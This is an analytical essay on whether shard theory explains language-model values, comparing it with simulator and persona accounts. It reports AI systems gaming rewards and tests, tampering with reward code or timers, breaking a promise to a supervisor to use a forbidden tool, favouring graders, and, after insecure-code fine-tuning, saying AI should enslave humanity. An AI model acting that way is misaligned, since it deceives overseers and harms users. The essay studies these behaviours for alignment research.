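Edward James Young and colleagues came closest to deliberately building a contextual disposition. They trained Nemotron, a model with 120 billion weights, on documents explaining that AIs can be misaligned in a special mode, marked by a newly invented token, but are aligned otherwise. They report that misalignment then generalised selectively. This shows that text can tie a disposition to a context, much as the "good" and "bad" labels did in 2023. But the documents stated the rule outright, so the model could have learned it as a fact about AIs and acted on it.

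None of these experiments looked inside the models for a part that could be a shard. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could search the one trained on good examples for a part whose removal brings back the misaligned choices without affecting its knowledge of AI.

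## What reward adds when a model already has concepts and habits

Unlike the baby in Pope and Turner's story, a language model begins reinforcement learning with habits for almost every kind of text, some far stronger than others. Its later behaviour depends on both those habits and the rewards, and in an idealised case we can calculate how much each contributes.

### How rewards change the odds

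When developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model, they often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The quantity to maximise is then:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here π₀ is the starting model (taken to be the base model), π is the model in training, *x* is a complete answer and *r(x)* is its reward. The second term penalises the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the answers π writes. It grows as π shifts towards answers that the base model would rarely give. β sets the strength of the penalty.

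Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the optimum, r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) has the same value for every answer. If it didn't, moving some probability from an answer with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the objective. Solving for π(x) gives the formula.

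Suppose the base model is 100 times as likely to answer a complaint with an apology (A) as with a joke (B). After ideal training, the ratio is:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = 100 \times \exp\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

If raters like the two answers equally, the ratio stays at 100 to 1. For the joke to become as likely as the apology, its reward has to be higher by β × ln 100, or about 4.6β.

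| β | Extra reward B needs to draw level | Ratio of A to B if B earns 1 and A earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 37 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 1 to 220 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 1 to about 10⁴¹ |

Reward history alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome. With a weak penalty, a clear difference in reward overrides almost any habit, but where rewards are tied, the base model's preference remains. Ties are probably common because a rater or an automatic test responds to only a few features of an answer. This may be part of why models in the alignment pretraining experiment made misaligned choices at such different rates after identical post-training.

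The formula also raises a problem for shard theory's claim that values depend on the course of training. The optimum depends on the base model, the rewards and β, but not on the order in which the rewards arrive. If reinforcement learning always reached this optimum, the claim could hold for pretraining but not for reinforcement learning.

### Where real training departs from the formula

Pope described reinforcement learning to Filan as sampling from the model on the condition of high reward, which is a limiting case of the formula. Dymetman (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on the answer being correct. In Dymetman's example, a base model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and splits the other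 half between two wrong answers. In the limit, the correct answers get 20%, 44% and 36%, so they keep their relative proportions.

If β is zero, nothing preserves those proportions, because a model that always gives the same correct answer earns just as much reward. Some developers now leave out the penalty. Even with a small penalty, a real network usually can only approximate the ideal distribution. Dymetman compares a candidate that is close to the ideal but wrong 7% of the time with one that is wrong 2% of the time and gives the same answer 88% of the time. When the penalty is weak enough, the second scores better. Real training thus tends to narrow a model's behaviour more than conditional sampling would.

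*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) reports this narrowing in models pretrained from scratch. The pretraining text included solutions to maths problems in several recognisable formats, and the researchers then rewarded correct answers. Within one pass through the training problems, the models typically wrote almost everything in a single format. One model began with 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, yet the rarer format took over. Conditional sampling would only have multiplied each format's share by its accuracy. If the rarer format had been right twice as often, for example, the two would have ended up nearly even.

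When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the more common format in pretraining, the model started reward training with similar shares, but this time the more common format came to dominate. That format had been the less accurate of the two, and overall accuracy fell. The starting shares therefore don't capture everything that matters about a base model.

Shard theory would predict this kind of competition between dispositions, although a format for maths solutions isn't a value. The ordinary mathematics of the policy gradient predicts the same result without the need for shards, because frequent behaviour is strengthened more often. In another run, a stronger penalty preserved some of the losing formats.

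### Old skills and new ones

Researchers also dispute whether reward can give a model abilities it lacked. They often test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that reward-trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt, but that the base models solved more problems when both had many. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. When given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. Reward had made successes more reliable, though the study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning itself.

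In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found a clearer case of reward adding something new. They pretrained a small transformer on an artificial language in which certain strings shorten to single letters, so that "dff" might become "b". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, working one step at a time used too many tokens. The pretrained model failed all 32 of the hardest problems even with 1,024 attempts at each, whereas the reward-trained model could reliably solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts.

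Reward first strengthened the individual steps. Later the model began to combine several steps into valid shortcuts, which it reused on new problems. This resembles the baby's progress from reflexes to plans, because new computations grew out of ones that reward had already strengthened. But the shortcuts emerged only if pretraining had organised the individual steps into suitable procedures.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful attempts. The copy improved sooner but then levelled off. Imitation reproduced every step of a successful attempt, including invalid ones that happened to do no harm. Reinforcement learning added a comparison between successes and failures on the same problem, which imitation lacked, so steps that were more common in failures became rarer.

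These findings are compatible if the effect of reward depends on what the base model can already do, as *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, reward can make it common. If the model has all the component skills but never combines them during training, there may be no success to reward. In Qu's experiments with small models, reinforcement learning could fail for this reason, and a modest number of worked examples that combined the skills then made it effective. If the component skills are missing, the model needs other training first. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly found real gains only on tasks that were difficult but not out of reach.

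All this evidence concerns skills. Many dispositions are easier to produce than a long chain of reasoning, since a base model can flatter someone or cheat on a test within a few lines. These dispositions should appear early in reinforcement learning, so reward can strengthen them. The same applies to dispositions towards reward itself, which Turner overlooked in 2022.

### The argument Turner withdrew

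In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Offered the choice, it would take the reward for eating pizza over the pizza. Turner thought reinforcement learning was unlikely to produce such an agent, and part of the argument ran as follows:

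1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it.
2. For reward to become an agent's main goal, this probably has to happen early in training. An agent that already cares about putting trash away will avoid turning itself into one that doesn't.
3. Early in training, the agent doesn't know what reward is, so it has no thoughts about reward to strengthen.

Turner considered the objection that a young robot might think "putting this trash away will lead to reward". Turner replied that a robot in a blue room might equally think "putting this trash away will lead to the wall being blue", and that there was no reason to expect either thought. The reply is reasonable for a robot that starts from random weights. It also seems to fit people, who come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system.

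In a 2025 follow-up, Turner withdrew the argument as applied to language models because its third step fails for them. Language models start reinforcement learning "already 'literate'", with concepts of reward and of AIs that pursue it. Thoughts about reward can therefore be active when the model first receives reward, and according to the argument's first step, reward can then strengthen those thoughts.

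The correction removes a reason to think that models won't seek reward, but it doesn't show that they will. Suppose a model works out what its grader wants once for every 100 times it simply does the task. If both approaches earn the same reward, the formula leaves that ratio unchanged. Thinking about the grader should become more common mainly where it earns more reward, for instance because the tests have loopholes or the grader has predictable tastes.

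Turner still maintains that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals. Turner also expects, though less confidently than in 2022, that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a system that mainly pursues its reward signal. One reason for the lower confidence is that models already know about reward. Another is self-fulfilling misalignment, since models may have learned from text that smart AIs chase reward. Turner also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

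### What the tampering result can show

By 2025, reward hacking was common among language models, and people asked Turner whether this proved the 2022 essay wrong. Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to do well on a task, such as writing the expected output of each test into its program. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that calculates it. Turner classed almost everything observed so far as specification gaming.

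Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the function was clearly broken.

This is good evidence that tampering was rare in that experiment, but weak evidence about motives. A model that wanted reward might not notice that it could tamper, or might find ordinary work a safer way to get reward. Turner acknowledges that reward optimization includes choosing ordinary actions because they bring reward, and that nobody knows how to test for this reliably. Even if a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating how AIs talk in its training text.

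The two behaviours can also be hard to tell apart. In the discussion of Turner's follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one reader recalled an AI that was told to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The reader thought this looked like reward optimization. Another reader classed the timer as an input to the reward function, much like a camera, which would make overwriting it specification gaming.

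A third reader thought that OpenAI's o3 had developed a drive to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts, even by tampering with the tests, but wouldn't seize the reward signal if it could. The reader called this drive one shard among several. On this view, current models already have a weak form of reward-seeking that counting cases of tampering would largely miss.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

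*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for this weaker form. A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developer intends, as long as the grader and the developer want the same thing. The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what each party wanted. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred, for example, single quotation marks in code and the company's leaders preferred double ones. They trained the other on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described only the preferences, not how AIs behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy then adopted the style it had learned the grader preferred, its beliefs about the grader were influencing what it wrote.

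They applied the method to four versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly. When the documents set users against the company's leaders instead, the results changed comparatively little over training.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Other models became more sensitive to the grader after reward training in which they had learned to cheat on tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI,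 the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 did more unspoken reasoning about graders as its training went on. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

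This is fairly strong support for the mechanism in Turner's correction, in which reinforcement learning makes a model act more on a concept of reward it already has. The disposition also seems to depend on context, as a shard for pleasing graders would. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and less certain, and the researchers don't know why. They suggest that a model might think about graders in tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning, but in ordinary chat rely on what satisfies users.

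However, the evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run, and the method can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Following a grader's tastes also isn't tampering, so the evidence doesn't refute Turner's narrower claim.

### Turner's two predictions

In the follow-up, Turner made two predictions about what won't happen. The first fails if a peer-reviewed paper, a major lab's technical report or a credible replication describes a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these conditions:

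1. When it can have either more reward without completing the task or the completed task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
2. The behaviour emerged from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on demonstrations of maximising it.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task isn't enough.

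The third condition makes this prediction harder to falsify than it would be under the 2022 definition. A model that always preferred reward to the task would count as a reward optimizer under that definition, but the prediction would still hold if the model never interfered with the reward signal.

Even a system that met all three conditions might have learned from its pretraining text that AIs pursue reward. The second prediction separates that possibility from an effect of reward. It fails only if the first one fails and at least one of the following is also true:

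- Researchers replicate the result in a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI, including reinforcement learning and reward hacking.
- The behaviour persists after researchers remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AI, using a method that earlier work has shown to be reliable.
- A credible analysis shows that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning alone, and that the model wasn't matching a pattern of what a misaligned AI would do.

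Training a model without text about AI is the most direct of these tests, but the remaining text would still describe students who study only for the exam and salespeople who work only for the bonus. A model could learn from these descriptions to please whoever evaluates it, and reward could strengthen that habit even if the model had never read about a misaligned AI.

Researchers could make a smaller version of the comparison now. Tice and colleagues have already pretrained one model on ordinary text and another on the same mixture with most text about AI removed. Researchers could give both models the same reinforcement learning on tasks with exploitable tests, then count how often each tries to tamper with the code that scores it. If both did so equally often, text about AI would probably not be the main cause. If only the model pretrained on ordinary text did so, the rewards would have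 produced a reward-seeker only in combination with the text about AI.

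## Whether the extended theory predicts anything that rival accounts do not

Turner specified in advance what would disprove his two predictions about reward-seeking. The proponents of extending shard theory to pretraining made no predictions that specific. They loosened the definition of a shard, and one of them suggested that prediction updates could count as reinforcement. Both changes made the theory fit language models better. But a theory can fit better simply because it rules out less, so we need a way to tell whether these changes improved it.

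Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, proposed a test for revised theories around 1970. When an observation contradicts a theory, scientists usually revise the theory rather than drop it. Lakatos considered this reasonable if the revised theory predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions turn out to be true. If the revision only accounts for what people already know, he counted it against the theory. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was departing from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there.

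### Sunflowers and trillions of tokens

The original shard theory passed the weaker test of ruling something out. In the 2022 essay, as Pope recounted to Filan, Turner pretended to explain why people feel anxious around very tall sunflowers. Shard theory would have to explain this by finding rewards in people's lives that could have strengthened the anxiety. There are none, because the genes supply no reward circuit related to tall sunflowers. So shard theory can't explain the anxiety, which is the right result because people don't have it.

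Everyone already knew that, so it isn't the kind of new fact Lakatos had in mind. Pope conceded that most of shard theory's successes are retrodictions, which account for things already known about people. But the sunflower example, like the chihuahua one, does show that a missing history can count against a proposed shard. The theory is less able to rule out good or bad values. Pope said it can't exclude evil, because a theory that did would be wrong about some humans.

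For a base model, the history is its pretraining text, which can run to trillions of tokens. It's hard to name a disposition that such a history rules out. The text includes horror stories about plants, lists of unusual phobias, and probably the shard theory essay itself, with its sunflower example. If a base model wrote about someone trembling in front of a sunflower, someone who searched the text hard enough could almost certainly find a passage to explain it.

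For language models, the frequency of a trait could partly serve as the evidence that its absence provides for people, because prediction trains a model to match the frequencies in its text. If gardeners in the text fear sunflowers in one passage out of 10,000, a base model that made them afraid in one out of ten would be a problem for the theory, but also for anyone who thinks that pretraining produces good predictors.

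Researchers can also deliberately remove a topic from the training data. Tice and colleagues filtered most text about AI out of the pretraining data, and their base model still chose misaligned actions fairly often. A defender of shard theory could plausibly say that the filter missed some passages, or that the model learned about seizing power from stories about kings. But if defenders can always point to some other passage, the theory doesn't rule out any behavior.

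An invented word, such as the token that Young and colleagues made up, is a cleaner case. The token shouldn't have triggered any particular behavior before they trained their model on documents about it. Every account of learning predicts that, too.

Any distinctive prediction from the extended theory will probably have to be about how a disposition spreads after training has produced it, a question on which rival accounts differ.

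### A simulator and its characters

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a model such as GPT isn't an agent with its own aims. janus compared it to the laws of physics, which determine how a person moves and how a rock falls but don't share the person's wishes. A language model similarly continues a text one token at a time, whether the text depicts a saint, depicts a swindler or reports the weather. The model plays roles, but janus didn't think there was a role-player underneath. A reader of *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes the passage where janus looks for a word that means roleplaying "minus the implication that someone is behind the mask".

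Much of the simulator account agrees with the extended shard theory. Neither account gives the model a single aim or a desire to predict accurately, and both imply that it will behave very differently in different contexts. So if the contextual values of language models are a success for shard theory, as Pope claims, they are also a success for the simulator account.

The simulator and shard accounts differ on what has the dispositions. When a base model finishes the letter to the landlord courteously, under the simulator account the courtesy belongs to the tenant whose letter the model is predicting, while under the shard account some part of the network favours courteous wording in letters like this one.

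One could try to distinguish the two accounts by adding a line that identifies the tenant as a notorious bully. If the model is predicting a person, the wording, the demands and the threats should all change together. If separate computations respond to separate features of the text, the formal opening should keep the wording fairly courteous even as the demands get worse.

The signals reaching a computation inside the network could include the fact that the writer is a bully, in which case the shard account predicts the same change as the simulator account. The two accounts can make different predictions only if someone says beforehand which signals activate the politeness shard.

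### One character, selected and refined

Marks and colleagues start from much the same idea as janus and don't claim it is original. Their account of post-training matters most for the comparison with shards. In the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what one character, the Assistant, is like. When developers train a model to give answer *y* to request *x*, Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to become more like the sort of character who would say *y* in response to *x*. Shard theory instead predicts that the training will strengthen the computations that led to *y*.

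In both accounts, pretraining can supply dispositions and post-training can then strengthen some of them. Marks and colleagues cite research on models' internals that supports this. Lu and colleagues found a direction in post-trained models' activations that seems to track how much the model is behaving as an assistant. They found the same direction in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful human characters. Minder and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model.

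The accounts differ in how much they predict one piece of training will change a model's behaviour. Suppose raters reward a model for apologising to angry customers. The shard account predicts more apologies in similar exchanges. The persona account predicts that the Assistant will become more like the kind of person who apologises to angry customers, who might also be more modest about their opinions and slower to refuse a favour.

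Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. They consider the possibility that post-training also produces a simple mechanism for choosing which character to present. For example, a model trained to hold users' attention might learn to switch to whichever character a user finds engaging, even though none of the characters has that goal. Such a mechanism would fit Pope's description of a shard as a contextually activated influence on decisions.

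### Training on insecure code

Emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from a narrow task to unrelated ones, is a good case for comparing the accounts because it surprised people. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code. The examples showed no other misconduct.

According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary of the published paper, GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. On a selected set of unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, up from 0%. When asked for philosophical reflections, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity, and some of its advice on other subjects was harmful or violent. The English summary adds that the effect appeared in several leading models, and that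 how the behaviour spreads from one task to another remains unclear.

The controls are at least as informative. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. Marks and colleagues report the same when the user's prompt explicitly requests insecure code. In the two insecure-code controls, the model learned from essentially the same vulnerable programs as when the effect appeared, so the programs alone can't explain the broad effect, which also depended on whether the user had wanted the vulnerability.

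The persona account explains this neatly. A strict form of it treats training as an update on evidence about who is answering:

$$P(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto P(\text{character}) \times P(y \mid x, \text{character})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially assigns a 97% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer, 2% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. If nobody asks for a vulnerability, the careful programmer would still write vulnerable code 1% of the time, the careless one 30% and the malicious one 80%.

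| Character | Before training | After one vulnerable program | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 97% | 41% | 1% |
| Careless programmer | 2% | 25% | 22% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 34% | 77% |

A malicious programmer is more likely than a careful one to wish people harm in general, so the misbehaviour spreads to conversations unrelated to code. If the user asks for the vulnerability as part of a security lesson, all three characters would probably supply it, so the probabilities hardly change.

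Taken literally, though, this calculation predicts too strong an effect. After many such examples, the careful programmer's probability would be almost zero, yet GPT-4o avoided misaligned answers on about 80% of the selected questions. A malicious character might often hide its malice, but the calculation doesn't explain why the rate of misaligned answers was about 20%. Marks and colleagues also think the strict form goes somewhat too far.

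### Which account expected a broad effect

It isn't clear that anyone used either account to predict the result. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that AI safety experts failed to foresee it in a pre-registered survey. Marks and colleagues published their version of the persona account in February 2026, after the finding, so it also explains the result in retrospect. But the ideas behind it date back to at least 2022 and imply a broad effect without any adjustment.

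The persona account also explains some related results that look strange on the shard account. For instance, a model that learns to use archaic names for birds may also say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. This makes sense if training has shifted the model towards a character from that time. Bird names and the number of states don't otherwise seem to share a context.

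Evidence from inside models also supports the persona account. Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment and found that a feature they called "toxic persona" had become more active. Increasing its activity made misbehaviour more common, and reducing it made misbehaviour less common. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. The persona account implies that something like this feature should exist. The finding counts for more than an explanation after the fact because the researchers could instead have found that fine-tuning had built the misbehaviour from scratch.

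The original shard theory suggests a narrower effect here, as it did for bad medical advice, because a request for code isn't much like a question about the future of humanity. A supporter can reply that while the model writes a hidden flaw into someone's program, a computation that favours secretly harming the user may be active, in which case training strengthens it. If this computation also operates in conversations about health or politics, the misbehaviour will appear there too. When the user has asked for the flaw, a computation that follows instructions produces it, so training strengthens that computation instead.

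This explanation covers the controls as well as the main result, and it may be true. But if the misbehaviour had stayed within code, the same supporter could have said the shard was about code. The theory allows both results unless someone specifies beforehand how wide a shard's context is. By Lakatos's test, emergent misalignment therefore doesn't support the theory.

In 2023, Pope gave a partial basis for a prediction. He told Filan about a network that had learned to tell whether points lay inside a circle. Correcting the network at one point on the edge tended to change the radius of the whole circle rather than make a small bump at that point. Pope also thought that deep learning favours functions that change little from one input to the next. "Always be honest" should therefore be easier to learn than honesty that depends on whether the user would notice a lie.

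By the same reasoning, being harmful in general should be easier to learn than being harmful only in code. Intelligibberish reports that the general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and was more robust to disturbances.

These ideas are about deep learning as a whole and fit awkwardly with shards. If training favours dispositions that vary little with context, it's less clear why a network should develop a different influence for each kind of situation. Pope would probably answer that the training data force a network to make distinctions, since he said this about the even simpler policy of always giving the same reply. That seems right, but we would then need to study the data to find out how finely a model's behaviour divides, and shard theory provides no method for doing this.

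Researchers could turn the shard explanation into a prediction by specifying, before any fine-tuning, where misbehaviour should appear. They would record which features are active when the model writes insecure code, then find other kinds of conversation that activate the same features. They would predict that after fine-tuning, misbehaviour will appear in those conversations and stay rare elsewhere.

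Suppressing features one at a time could help distinguish the shard account from the persona account. Chen and colleagues found that a direction for "evil" breaks down into smaller features, including ones for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. If suppressing the insult feature stopped the insults but not the manipulation, and training could strengthen either behavior without the other, a persona would look like a bundle of shards. If the two behaviors always changed together, the persona would be the more useful unit.

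### Where the rivals run into trouble

The rival accounts also have cases they don't easily explain. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 equals 8, the model correctly reasoned that it does, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. People rarely do this, so one wouldn't expect it from a human-like character. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model was trying to combine two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, as a character who answers no to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions, and as one who knows the answer.

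The shard account is simpler. A habit of answering "no", which this kind of question activates, briefly outweighs the computation that produces the correct sum. But anyone who thinks of networks as collections of habits could give the same explanation, and a habit of answering "no" to arithmetic questions isn't a value.

An experiment with coin flips counts against the strict simulator account. In the prompt, a user sets a probability problem if a coin lands heads and asks for a plan to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text stops just before the user gives the result. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails roughly equal chances, and the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically did. The post-trained model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it generally favoured the outcome that led to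 the task it preferred.

Post-training had therefore given the model a preference that affected text outside the Assistant's own turns. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes. A shard theorist can say that the prompt activated influences that training had formed around similar tasks. However, when Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the sentence as if it were part of a computer file, and the Assistant's habits had no visible effect. Both accounts are compatible with both results, but neither predicts which prompts will bring out the Assistant's preferences.

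### Whether shards add anything to neural networks

Critics questioned how much the theory predicts even for reinforcement learners. Fabien Roger compared it with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In Roger's simplified version, an encoder E represents the situation, a decoder D turns this representation into actions, and a value head V estimates from the same representation how good the situation is. Something close to self-supervised learning trains E and D, and occasional hard-coded rewards train V and E. Shard theory seems to replace V with a collection of shards. But V is already a neural network, and neural networks often learn context-dependent things, so Roger wasn't sure how much predictive power the shards added.

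One reply to a similar challenge was that the best way to falsify shard theory is to test its assumptions. For example, if the brain didn't learn by reinforcement, the 2022 essay's argument would fail. This is a fair answer for humans, because nobody designed the brain's learning process and scientists can still be wrong about it. It doesn't help with language models, because their developers know how they train them. Whether pretraining counts as reinforcement is largely a question of definition.

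Roger also asked whether shards were just a way of describing networks in human terms or a claim about what kind of network V is. The second reading gives the theory more content, because shard theory then predicts fairly separate influences that are inactive most of the time. It would be wrong if a network responded to context through a single tangled circuit, in which every update slightly shifted every tendency and no part had its own function. The maze network offered some evidence of separate influences, but there is still little evidence of them for values in base models.

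Another critic said shard theory is a new description of what many machine learning researchers already assume, that networks are sets of heuristics, and is neither a theory nor a hypothesis. Turner replied that people who assume this usually picture shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory describes heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence. The difference is real in the story of the baby, whose planning grows out of her reflexes. It is less clear for language models. Pope's own guess is that they are a fuzzy lookup table of mostly shallow patterns, which is close to the picture Turner was rejecting.

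### Policy gradients under another name

In 2025 a commenter argued that the good parts of shard theory mostly explain policy gradient learning to people who work on AI safety. The commenter thought this was worth doing but objected to broader claims about the theory's novelty. Another participant doubted that safety researchers needed the explanation, but credited the theory with drawing attention to the neglected possibility that developers might shape a model's goals by choosing rewards carefully.

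Turner claimed more for it, but the critic pointed out that people had long worried about models earning reward for the wrong reasons. Readers of the re-contextualization experiment made the same point. It seems right, though Pope and Turner drew more hopeful conclusions from the same mechanism.

If the critic is right, the extension to pretraining has the same weakness. The formula for a prediction update is nearly the same as the one for a policy gradient, so anything we can derive from "each update strengthens whatever made the text more probable" we can also derive from the formula, without referring to shards.

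The critic thought the more interesting question was how much the result of training depends on the path it takes. Shard theory could make a risky prediction here, but its proponents have said different things. Strong dependence on the path is one of the nine theses in Chan's summary. But Pope wrote, in a note added to the interview, that deep learning "just isn't that delicate". He cited a study in which image classifiers with different designs, trained on different data, learned images in a similar order.

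These views may be compatible if some outcomes depend on the path and others don't. In the alignment pretraining experiments, for example, documents about AI had a larger effect when they came at the end. But to get a prediction from the theory, someone would have to say which outcomes depend on the path, and how strongly.

### If models become more coherent

Some critics accept shard theory as a description of today's models but expect it to stop applying. One contributor to the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* thinks it describes current language models' decisions fairly well, but that it fits animals better than adult humans and that greater intelligence and reflection tend to break its assumptions. A smarter model might become more coherent until it was effectively maximising whichever of its competing goals had prevailed,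 or it might form an accurate concept of reward and start to pursue it. The contributor considers both to be default outcomes.

Another participant was unsure that this is a criticism, since one of the nine theses is already that goal-directed shards will take over. If so, it's hard to say what would count against the theory, because competing shards would explain a model's inconsistency and one shard having won would explain its consistency. The theory would need an account of how quickly goal-directed shards take over and under what conditions. Turner has acknowledged a substantial gap in the theory between the simple reflexes it starts with and the shards that negotiate with one another it ends with.

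Pope is more definite about where the process stops. He used to think that shards would make every mutually beneficial trade, until the agent behaved as if it had a single utility function. He now thinks this would take far too much computation, because the shards would have to predict every context the agent might face and weigh themselves accordingly. The number of possible contexts probably grows exponentially. This is a reason to doubt perfect coherence, but an agent could fall well short of that and still pursue one goal in nearly everything it does.

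Filan asked whether this meant that future systems won't optimise for roughly the same thing regardless of context. Pope said yes, and added that such systems may be possible to build but would be very useless. As an example, Pope described a language model that its developers had over-optimised for positive sentiment. It steered conversations towards a wedding party, and when it couldn't, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding party.

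This is the clearest prediction Pope made about AI systems, but it needs to be more precise. Filan objected that turning every conversation towards weddings takes flexibility, since each conversation poses a new problem. A system can therefore be adaptable and still have one aim. The word "useful" is also vague enough that one could dismiss any single-minded system as not useful enough. A clear counterexample would be a system that worked well for months as a programmer, a negotiator and a researcher while treating every task as a means to the same end.

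Pope also expected that learning methods other than prediction combined with reinforcement would either not work or "secretly be the same". The second possibility makes this claim hard to refute, because a supporter could redescribe a successful new method as the old one.

Another of Pope's arguments could lead to a better test. People who want to stay fit sometimes hide their Oreos. This would be pointless for someone who assigned fixed values to Oreos and fitness, because seeing the packet wouldn't change either value. It makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates an otherwise inactive influence on the person's choices, and their other influences lead them to prevent that.

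A language model agent made of shards might do something similar when it writes notes for its own later use, such as leaving out details that would tempt it to abandon a task. Finding this would count against the view that the agent has a single fixed ranking of outcomes. But it wouldn't favour shard theory over the persona account, because a model that imitates people could have learned to do this from them.

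### What each claim rules out

The rivals in the table are the simulator and persona accounts. "Pretrained models" includes post-trained models when a claim is about the effects of post-training.

| Claim | What it ruled out for reward learners | What it rules out for pretrained models | Whether a rival says the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different contexts activate different influences | An agent that pursues one aim everywhere | A base model that behaves the same way whatever text it receives | Yes, the simulator account does |
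| These influences are fairly separate parts of the network | A single tangled circuit in which no part has its own job | The same, though tests in base models have been limited | No, the persona account expects a character's traits to change together |
| A disposition needs a history that could have produced it | Fear of tall sunflowers | Very little, unless researchers control the text | Yes, both do |
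| Learners don't generally aim at their training signal | Reward-seeking in a learner that had no thoughts about reward when reward came | A base model that steers towards text that is easy to predict | Yes, the simulator account does |
| Prediction supplies knowledge and reward supplies values | Values that form without any reward | Different values after different pretraining text and identical post-training, which is what Tice and colleagues found | No, both trace much of a model's behaviour to its pretraining text |
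| An influence is most active in situations like those that formed it | An influence that is strongest in unfamiliar situations | Broad misbehaviour after training on insecure code, unless "similar" covers harm of any kind | No, the persona account expects a broad effect |
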